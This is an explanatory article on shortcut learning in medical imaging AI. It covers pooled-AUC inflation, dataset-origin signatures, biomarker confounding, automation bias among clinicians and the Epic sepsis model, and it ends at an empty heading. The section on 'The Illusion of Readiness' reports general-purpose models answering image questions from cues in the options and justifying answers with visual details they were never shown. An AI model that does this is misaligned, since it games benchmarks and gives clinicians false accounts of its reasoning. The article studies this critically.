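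According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks used differences between X-ray machines and markers that identified the clinical site. The announcement does not explain how a site could predict diet, but one possibility is that patients' habits differ between sites. Suppose half of the patients attend a clinic where 70% avoid beer, and the other half attend one where 40% do. A network that recognises only the clinic could answer "avoids beer" for every patient at the first and "drinks beer" for every patient at the second, and it would be right 65% of the time.

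The knee itself could also carry some information, since an X-ray may indicate a patient's sex, age or build, and drinking habits differ between such groups. The target is therefore implausible as a medical finding but may still be statistically linked to the body. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that the problem went beyond clues to race or gender, since a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

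The researchers tried to remove the unwanted cues, with only marginal success. Hill said that a network prevented from using one cue would learn another that it had previously ignored. Scimeca and colleagues had seen this with simple shapes, when networks that could no longer rely on colour used size instead.

Like the masking experiments, the knee study shows what a network can learn from a collection of images. A network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays would not necessarily rely on the clinic or the year. That would depend on how strongly those cues predict arthritis and how easily the network can detect the disease itself. The study is most relevant to claims that AI has found a new sign of disease in an image. The researchers' own result looked like such a discovery, and they knew it was spurious only because they had chosen an absurd target. Popular Science's *AI thought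 knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes them saying the models had uncovered no "hidden truth about beans or beer".

### Medical questions without the image

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 can answer written questions about an image, so researchers can alter the wording and the answer options as well as the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images.

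When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the 743 NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the 1,141 JAMA questions. These scores alone are not evidence of a fault, because a good doctor can often make a diagnosis from a patient's history, and the clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions were answerable from the text. But they do show that GPT-5's 86.6% on the JAMA questions is a poor measure of how well it reads images.

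Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. In many, the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would give 20% accuracy. They then shuffled the options and, in a separate test, replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions.

| Model | With image | Image removed | Image removed, options shuffled | Image removed, wrong options replaced |
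|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly, compared with the 35 expected from guessing, a gap very unlikely to be due to luck. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often declined to answer. Declining is the better response when the necessary image is missing, but every prompt discouraged it by telling the model to reply only with one of the options. The experiment shows that the other models could exploit cues in the questions, but it is weaker evidence that they would offer a diagnosis in a clinic if someone forgot to attach the scan.

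In the last column, where the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, the four models that usually answered fell to about chance, so the cues behind their advantage must have been largely in the original set of options. The models may have seen these published questions in training and memorized which answer went with which set. Or they may have exploited patterns in how people write such questions, for example by choosing the option that most resembled the others. Replacing the wrong options would defeat either method, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

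With the images restored, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. This gain would be expected if the model gets some information from the image and can easily rule out options unrelated to it.

The shuffling result deserves less weight. Gu and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that models had learned the positions of correct answers. But shuffling led GPT-5 to answer 10 fewer questions correctly without images and 8 more correctly with them. Gu and colleagues suggest that chance may explain the gain, and it could also explain much of the loss.

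In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret this as a failure to integrate the image with the text. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 16.7%, so the new image often did change its answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret. Clinicians' scores on the same altered questions would help show how much of the drop was due to difficulty.

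Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably reveal whether it used the image. Gu and colleagues found cases in which a model that was not given the image chose the right option and justified it with visual details it could not have seen. A doctor who read only the explanation might mistake it for a careful description of the scan. Instructing models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and it lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini on the two sets of questions where the researchers tried it.

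### What altered images can miss

An altered image may be unlike any the model would receive in practice. Black rectangles do not occur on real skin, and a digital scale bar may lack the shadows and blur of a real one. A changed prediction could then mean that the model responds badly to strange images in general, not that it has learned to associate the altered feature with disease. Using real ink on real skin largely avoids this problem. Otherwise, researchers can add a control that looks equally odd but should be irrelevant, such as a plain strip the same size as the scale bar. If the strip and the scale bar change the score equally, the markings on the bar probably did not cause the change.

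Software that generates realistic images could make the alterations less conspicuous. *RoentMod*, for example, adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. However, such software might also change other features.

An unchanged prediction shows only that a particular alteration made no difference in the images tested. Testing just the two harmless scale bars would not have revealed the problem with the other four, and a test with purple ink may not reveal how a classifier responds to black ink. Features may also matter only in combination, as when a model uses a ruler only in pictures from one hospital. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations to test.

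Some features also cannot be edited separately. Researchers cannot erase the year from a knee X-ray, because it may show up as slight differences in contrast, resolution and the positioning of the leg. To find out whether such a feature affects a model's accuracy, they have to compare groups of existing images that differ in it.

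## Re-analysis by subgroup and by hospital

Researchers can group existing images by hospital, scanner or type of tumour and calculate a model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy is often lower within these groups than on all the images together, because combining images from different hospitals can raise a model's AUC even if it detects no signs of the disease.

### How pooling can raise the AUC

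Suppose hospital A has 10 cancers in 1,000 exams and hospital B has 300 in 1,000. A model scores each exam only by its hospital, giving every exam from B the same high score and every exam from A the same low one. Within either hospital all the scores are equal, so every comparison of a cancer with a healthy exam is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

The pooled set has 310 cancers and 1,690 healthy exams, which make 523,900 pairs. Ties count as half.

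| Cancer from | Healthy exam from | Number of pairs | Higher score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | Cancer | 297,000 |
| B | B | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie | 105,000 |
| A | A | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | Tie | 4,950 |
| A | B | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | Healthy exam | 0 |

pooled AUC = (297,000 + 105,000 + 4,950) / 523,900 = 0.78

The pairs in the top row raise the model's pooled AUC and those in the bottom row lower it, but the top row has 42 times as many pairs. If both hospitals had the same cancer rate, the two rows would contain equal numbers of pairs and the pooled AUC would be 0.50.

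The hospital helps predict cancer in an exam drawn at random from the pool, because an exam from B is 30 times as likely to show cancer. It doesn't help doctors at B, who already know where they work and need to know which of their own patients have cancer.

### Mammograms from two countries

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) found this effect in a model that detects breast cancer. They trained it on mammograms from a US university hospital and from OPTIMAM, a British research database with a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would find. In the screening exams used for testing, the cancer rate was 0.9% in the US data (102 of 11,593) and 31.4% in the UK data (590 of 1,880).

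The model had an AUC of 0.945 on the pooled exams, but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the UK exams. The arithmetic above, repeated with these counts, gives a pooled AUC of about 0.88 for a model that recognised only the country, so 0.945 is much weaker evidence of the model's skill than it appears.

To test whether the model relied on the country, the researchers split the test exams into two subsets. The bias-aligned subset had UK cancers and US healthy exams, so a model that gave UK exams higher scores would do well on it. The bias-conflicting subset had US cancers and UK healthy exams, so scoring UK exams higher would cause errors. The AUCs on the two subsets differed by 0.367. Other published figures imply that the AUC was roughly 0.98 on the bias-aligned subset and 0.61 on the bias-conflicting subset.

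The researchers then retrained the model, sampling cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries so that the country no longer predicted cancer. This reduced the difference to 0.092, and the implied AUC on the bias-conflicting subset rose to about 0.84. Next, they trained only on screening exams, leaving out diagnostic ones, which doctors order when they already have reason for concern.

| Training | US and UK pooled | US only | UK only |
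|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Balanced by country | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled AUC fell at each step while the AUC within each country rose. A developer who chose between these models by pooled AUC would have picked the one that performed worst within each country. The US gains are uncertain because the test set had only 102 US cancers and the 95% intervals overlap, but the UK gain from balancing is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

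The diagnostic exams had caused a similar problem. Their cancer rate in the US data was 10.2%, about 11 times the rate among screening exams. The model balanced by country had AUCs of 0.861 on US screening exams and 0.862 on US diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on the two together. Leaving out the diagnostic exams removed 42% of the cancers from the training data but did not lower the AUC on screening exams.

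A remaining difference between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets could have causes other than the model still relying on the country. The UK women were about six years older on average, and the cancers in one collection may have been easier to see. The change after balancing is better evidence of reliance on the country, because the researchers changed how often each type of exam appeared in training and kept the test exams the same.

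#### Labels and scanners

Mammograms often carry view markers, small printed labels that show which breast was imaged and from what angle. Tsue and colleagues erased everything except these markers and trained a model on what was left. It had an AUC of 0.691 on the US exams and 0.542 on the UK exams. In the US training data, images without markers were about twice as likely to show cancer as images with them.

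The researchers erased the markers before training the three models in the table, so something else must have caused the original model's bias toward UK exams. A separate network could still distinguish exams from the two countries with an AUC of 0.954. The supplementary images show differences in contrast and brightness even between two scanners from the same manufacturer.

The newer of those scanners had a higher cancer rate in both countries, and even the final model tended to give images from that scanner higher scores. Even so, the AUC for the pooled images was no higher than the AUC for each scanner separately. Comparing pooled and separate AUCs is a useful check, but a model can pass it and still have a shortcut. The researchers could not balance the scanners as they had balanced the countries, because too few US cancers came from the older scanner.

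The company Whiterabbit AI funded the study. The results show how a pooled AUC can mislead, but because all the training and test exams came from the same two sources, they don't show how well the repaired model would work at a third hospital.

### Adding outside cancers to local data

Screening programmes find few cancers, so developers often want to add cancer cases from other collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this helps. They started with 5,997 exams from the provincial screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, described in *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (2024). They added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection of digital mammograms and from an older collection of scanned films.

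The researchers cropped every image to the breast, removed labels and put the brightness on a common scale. A network already trained on mammograms then converted each image into a list of numbers. They left that network unchanged and trained only a final linear layer, which turned the numbers into a prediction. They tested every version on the same local images.

| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
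|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| With scanned films | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

Training on more abnormal cases made the model worse at finding abnormalities. The researchers suspected that it was learning to recognise where an image came from. All the outside exams were abnormal, so the model could label them correctly from their origin alone.

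In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new final layer to identify which collection each exam came from. It was right for 98.8% to 100% of exams, depending on the collection, with an average AUC of 0.9998. This is very strong evidence that each collection has its own signature and that standard preparation does not remove it.

The evidence that the screening model relied on those signatures is weaker. One layer identified the collections and another checked for abnormalities. Both received the same list of numbers, so the experiment shows that the list encoded the signatures, but not that the model used them to check for abnormalities.

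Another of the study's results counts against heavy reliance on whether an image looked foreign. The researchers tested the models on mixed sets, in which the healthy exams were local and many of the abnormal ones came from outside. A model that had learned to call foreign-looking images abnormal should have done extremely well on these sets. The model trained with Chinese cases had an AUC of only 0.653 on one of them, barely above its 0.644 on local images. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues treat these tests as supplementary and rightly take them as further evidence that outside data did not help.

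A simpler possible explanation for at least part of the decline is the mix of images in each training batch. Every batch of 80 images contained 20 abnormal ones, whatever their source. The local data included at most 149 abnormal exams (the paper also gives a rate of 1.29%, which would mean only about 77), while the outside collections supplied thousands of images. Once the researchers added those collections, most of the 20 abnormal images in a batch would therefore have come from them. The outside cases tend to have clearly visible lesions, so the model may have learned to detect obvious tumours but not the subtle ones that screening is meant to catch. Fixing the number of local abnormal images in each batch would help to distinguish this explanation from the shortcut.

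The size of the decline is also uncertain. The test set held a fifth of the exams, so it would have included about 30 abnormal ones at most. The main analysis treated the four views of each exam as separate images, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their p-values too low. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the AUC was lower with each outside collection and lowest with both.

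### Inferring a mutation from a related change

Doctors choose some cancer drugs by testing the tumour for molecular features called biomarkers. These tests take time and money, so researchers have trained models to predict the results from images of stained tissue that pathologists already examine. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of work up to March 2026, covers 110 such studies in digestive and liver cancers alone.

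*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models detect the biomarkers themselves. The study included 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026).

The main example is BRAF, a gene mutated in some colorectal cancers. Many of those tumours also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. MSI often changes how a tumour looks under the microscope, for example by attracting many immune cells. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore get a good score by recognising MSI.

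An independent study shows how good that score can be. In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict many biomarkers at once and tested it on 645 patients from two cohorts not used in training.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 |

Suppose someone knew only each tumour's MSI status and predicted a BRAF mutation whenever MSI was present. That rule would detect 96 of the 135 mutations (71% sensitivity) and correctly classify 429 of the 510 tumours without one (84% specificity). Its AUC would be 0.78, the same as the trained model's AUC for BRAF.

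The equal AUCs do not prove that the model used only MSI. Among tumours without MSI, those with a BRAF mutation scored slightly higher than the others, so the model had probably detected some effect of the mutation itself. A pathologist's review suggested that one sign of the mutation might be tumour budding, in which small clusters of cells break away from the edge of a tumour. But the model separated mutated from unmutated tumours poorly within this group, and Gustav and colleagues conclude that its predictions depended considerably on the appearance of MSI.

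#### Accuracy within subgroups

Dawood and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many biomarkers. They identified biomarkers that tend to occur together or exclude each other, then compared a model's performance within groups of patients with the same status for the related biomarker. If a model detects BRAF mutations directly, it should still separate mutated from unmutated tumours when all the tumours have MSI.

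According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, accuracy fell substantially within such groups, and it also fell among tumours of the same grade. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks, which routine reports already include. For certain biomarkers, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from grade alone.

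That comparison is useful because it can be made without knowing what the model has learned. A hospital that already has the grade would gain about five percentage points by adding the model, whether or not the model recognises the biomarker. The figures apply to selected tasks, so other such models may outperform grade by a wider margin.

#### Objections from the journal's referees

*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the referees' comments and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee asked whether the problem was specific to the models Dawood and colleagues had chosen, since other groups had reported good results from predicting several biomarkers together. The researchers added two versions of a model built on TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slide images with their pathology reports. One version predicted a single biomarker and the other several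 at once. The table gives their AUCs for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer.

| Model | Original collection, all tumours | Original collection, high-grade | Second collection, all tumours | Second collection, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models did worse when all the tumours were high-grade, which supports the view that the problem is not specific to one method. Predicting several biomarkers together helped on the second collection but did not remove the decline.

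For one biomarker, however, the model's performance fell much more when it was tested on the second collection than when the test was restricted to high-grade tumours. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the correlation between grade and TP53 mutations. This is plausible, but two collections can also differ in how laboratories prepare and scan the slides.

Another of their models had an even larger drop. Its AUC among high-grade tumours fell from 0.70 in the original collection to 0.36 in the second, which is worse than chance. The researchers point out that TP53 mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in the original collection and less common in the second. Recorded grade cannot by itself explain the reversed ranking, however, because all the tumours in this group were high-grade. The model may have responded to finer differences than the recorded grade captures,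 or there may have been too few patients for a reliable estimate.

A second referee suggested that differences between populations could account for the results, so the researchers repeated their breast cancer analysis in 717 White patients. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that helps doctors decide on hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among the lowest-grade tumours, so race does not explain the decline. But in this part of the work they trained separate models for each grade, each on fewer patients, which could explain some of the difference.

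The referees also questioned the practical value of such models. One asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard laboratory test is available. Dawood and colleagues agreed that the models should not replace these tests. They suggested using the models to decide which tumours to test first, with a laboratory test to confirm the result, or to study old tissue samples that cannot be tested further.

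### Why a related biomarker is different from a ruler

A ruler appears beside a mole because a doctor put it there, and it may be absent from images taken at another clinic. MSI, by contrast, is part of the tumour's biology. Its link with BRAF mutations has biological causes and will often persist at other hospitals, so testing a model on outside patients may not reveal that it relies on MSI. Researchers also cannot crop MSI out of the image, because it shows in the tumour cells themselves.

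It is not obviously wrong for a model to use MSI, because tumours with MSI are more likely to have a BRAF mutation. A model that ignored this would give less accurate probabilities.

The patients at risk are those with only one of the two biomarkers. Of the 645 patients in the study by Gustav and colleagues, 81 had MSI without a BRAF mutation and 39 had a BRAF mutation without MSI, together 19% of the total. Doctors treat MSI with drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, and the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the protein it produces. A model that confuses the two biomarkers could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, even if its overall AUC is high.

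Whether this counts as a failure depends on how a hospital uses the model. If it uses the model to decide which samples go to the laboratory first, predictions based on a related biomarker may be good enough. If it uses the model instead of the laboratory test, it needs evidence that the model works within each MSI group.

### Earlier findings from chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had found similar problems in chest X-rays some years before, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of which showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health, 1.2% of which did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' images separately.

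The researchers also ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates. They assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the network did better on new images pooled from both hospitals than when both rates were 5%. The advantage did not carry over to images from a third source in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since the researchers had changed little besides the rates.

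In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. Most of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The model did far worse on patients without a drain, who still needed a diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax. Researchers still use chest drains to test methods for removing shortcuts, as in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

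In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported the extreme form of the pooling problem in models for detecting COVID-19. According to Tsue and colleagues, the COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images came from entirely different datasets. A model that recognised only which dataset an image came from would therefore have an AUC of 1.

### What a test at a new hospital can show

A fall in accuracy during external validation shows that the original figure does not apply to the new hospital. It does not show why.

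In the pneumonia study, for example, the network trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Most of this apparent failure to generalise came from comparing a pooled figure, which the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals had inflated, with a figure for one source. The network's AUC at each of the original hospitals was slightly lower than 0.815. The Indiana result was also imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

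A change in case mix, meaning the kinds of patients and the severity of their disease, can also lower accuracy even if the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model relies only on the appearance of tumours and finds 95% of large ones and 60% of small ones. At a hospital where 80% of tumours are large, its sensitivity is 88%. At a screening clinic where 40% are large, its sensitivity is 74%, although it finds the same share of tumours of each size as at the hospital.

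Real hospitals differ in several ways at once. In the pneumonia study, the average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the National Institutes of Health. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff often use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The diagnoses were not quite comparable either, because people assigned the labels in Indiana after reading the radiologists' reports, while software extracted them from the reports at the other two sites. Zech and colleagues say the study's main limitation is that they could not separate the effects of such differences.

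Researchers can reduce the effect of case mix by comparing similar cases. In the tumour example, they would compare large tumours at one hospital with large tumours at the other, then do the same for small ones, and the difference in sensitivity would disappear. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to demographic groups by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for each group before comparing them.

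Matching works only for differences that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records often omit subtle differences in how staff took images. If researchers suspect that poor image quality is the cause, they can blur images from the original hospital until they resemble those from the new one. A similar fall in accuracy would suggest that the model needs sharp images, whether it relies on signs of the disease or on a shortcut.

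Accuracy that holds up at a new hospital is encouraging but not conclusive. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* reports that a system for respiratory diseases had an AUC of 0.882 on CT scans and 0.841 on chest X-rays at a hospital with different patients, different scanners and poorer images. It is therefore unlikely that the system depended entirely on features peculiar to the original hospital. It could still have relied on irrelevant features common to both hospitals, as the skin-lesion networks did when two archives shared some artefacts.

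AUC can also stay stable when every patient's score rises, which at a fixed threshold would cause false alarms much as surgical ink did. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately on each test set so that the model would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. A hospital cannot do that when it starts using a model, because it does not yet know which of its patients have the disease. An external test is closer to real use if the researchers fix the threshold beforehand and report the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

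## Studies of clinicians and of systems in clinical use

Most medical models advise a clinician who makes the final decision. A shortcut therefore harms patients mainly when clinicians follow a wrong prediction or rely on the model for a warning it fails to give. Researchers have studied these risks by deliberately giving clinicians faulty advice and by checking the predictions of models that hospitals already use.

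### Biased predictions in simulated cases

Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of faulty advice in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

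The participants judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the biased model's fault visible by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

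| Predictions shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard, with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful effect is still possible. Even with a 7.2-point benefit, though, participants would have lost about four points.

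Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by roughly four times as much as standard predictions raised it. On these figures, a hospital's clinicians would see no overall gain in accuracy once about 20% of a model's predictions were biased and the rest were standard, or about 33% if the predictions came with explanations. A small overall gain could also hide a large loss for the patients who have the irrelevant feature, such as those over 80.

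The participants judged written cases and had little time to become familiar with the model. Clinicians who had used it for months might have learned when to ignore it, or might have come to trust it more.

Other studies give a more favourable view of explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. The maps helped them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Both studies tested whether explanations improve doctors' use of a helpful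 model. Noticing a systematic bias is harder, because the doctor has to work out why the model would highlight a bone and then decide to distrust the prediction.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

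| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm compared with working without AI, because the correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the later set. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the study didn't use a real AI product.

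*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study from 2025, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection, and the mammography study is evidence against it.

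Clinicians may not correct such errors even when they see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Patients recovered at the same rate regardless of their classification, but the physicians still gave the treatment more often to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged it more effective for them. The same happened in a second experiment, where the treatment worked for no one. Hospital staff usually get slower and less complete feedback than these physicians did, so they would probably find it harder to notice a shortcut.

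*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also from 2026, reports that warnings can reduce how much people adopt an AI system's bias. The experiments used fictitious syndromes and tissue images so that prior knowledge would not affect the results, so it is unclear how well a warning would work on a busy ward. A doctor also can't use a general warning to identify which predictions to distrust.

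### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplied software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems in 2021, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis before it developed. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several times an hour, the model used each patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

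Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). In 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It produced alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

Doctors were already treating many of those patients, which made the alerts even less useful. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one of them.

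Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to the model's target. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The target was therefore closer to a doctor recognising sepsis than to a patient developing it. Singh said the company's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically useful one, but he did not say that Epic's own analysis was wrong.

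### Did the model respond to doctors' suspicions?

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. An antibiotic order could therefore be a shortcut, like the ruler beside a mole, and a prediction based on it might not give the doctor who placed the order any new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them involving sepsis. They looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then took the highest score in each stay up to different cut-off times.

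| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The scores the model calculated before staff acted were no better than chance at predicting sepsis. The figure of 0.87 has little clinical meaning because it includes scores calculated after sepsis had developed.

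The drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 may have causes other than reliance on doctors' orders. Sepsis is harder to predict earlier in a stay, when the record contains less information. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The method may also have lowered sepsis patients' maximum scores relative to those of other patients. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis could contribute scores from several days, which gave them more chances of a high maximum. This difference could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had some skill.

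Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from the current stay. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Earlier timing alone could account for more than half of the drop in Epic's model, and one would expect the remaining 0.06 if that model also relied on orders. Among sepsis patients with similar numbers of orders on record, Epic's model still did worse before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, although the gap shrank as the number of orders grew.

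The AUC also differed by type of order. It was 0.61 for scores before any order for fluids but 0.53 for scores before an order for a blood culture, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. Timing could again explain part of the difference, since staff tended to order cultures earlier than fluids.

The data clearly show that at this hospital the model gave almost no useful warning before staff had begun to act. Part of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from the staff's own suspicions, though the data do not prove this. A direct test would be to remove the orders from a patient's record, recalculate the score and measure the change.

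Epic disputed the practical implications, and a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Even a weak model might improve outcomes, since an alert could speed up treatment that a doctor was only considering. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations. Differences between hospitals and in which scores the researchers counted both contribute to that range.

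### A redesigned sepsis model

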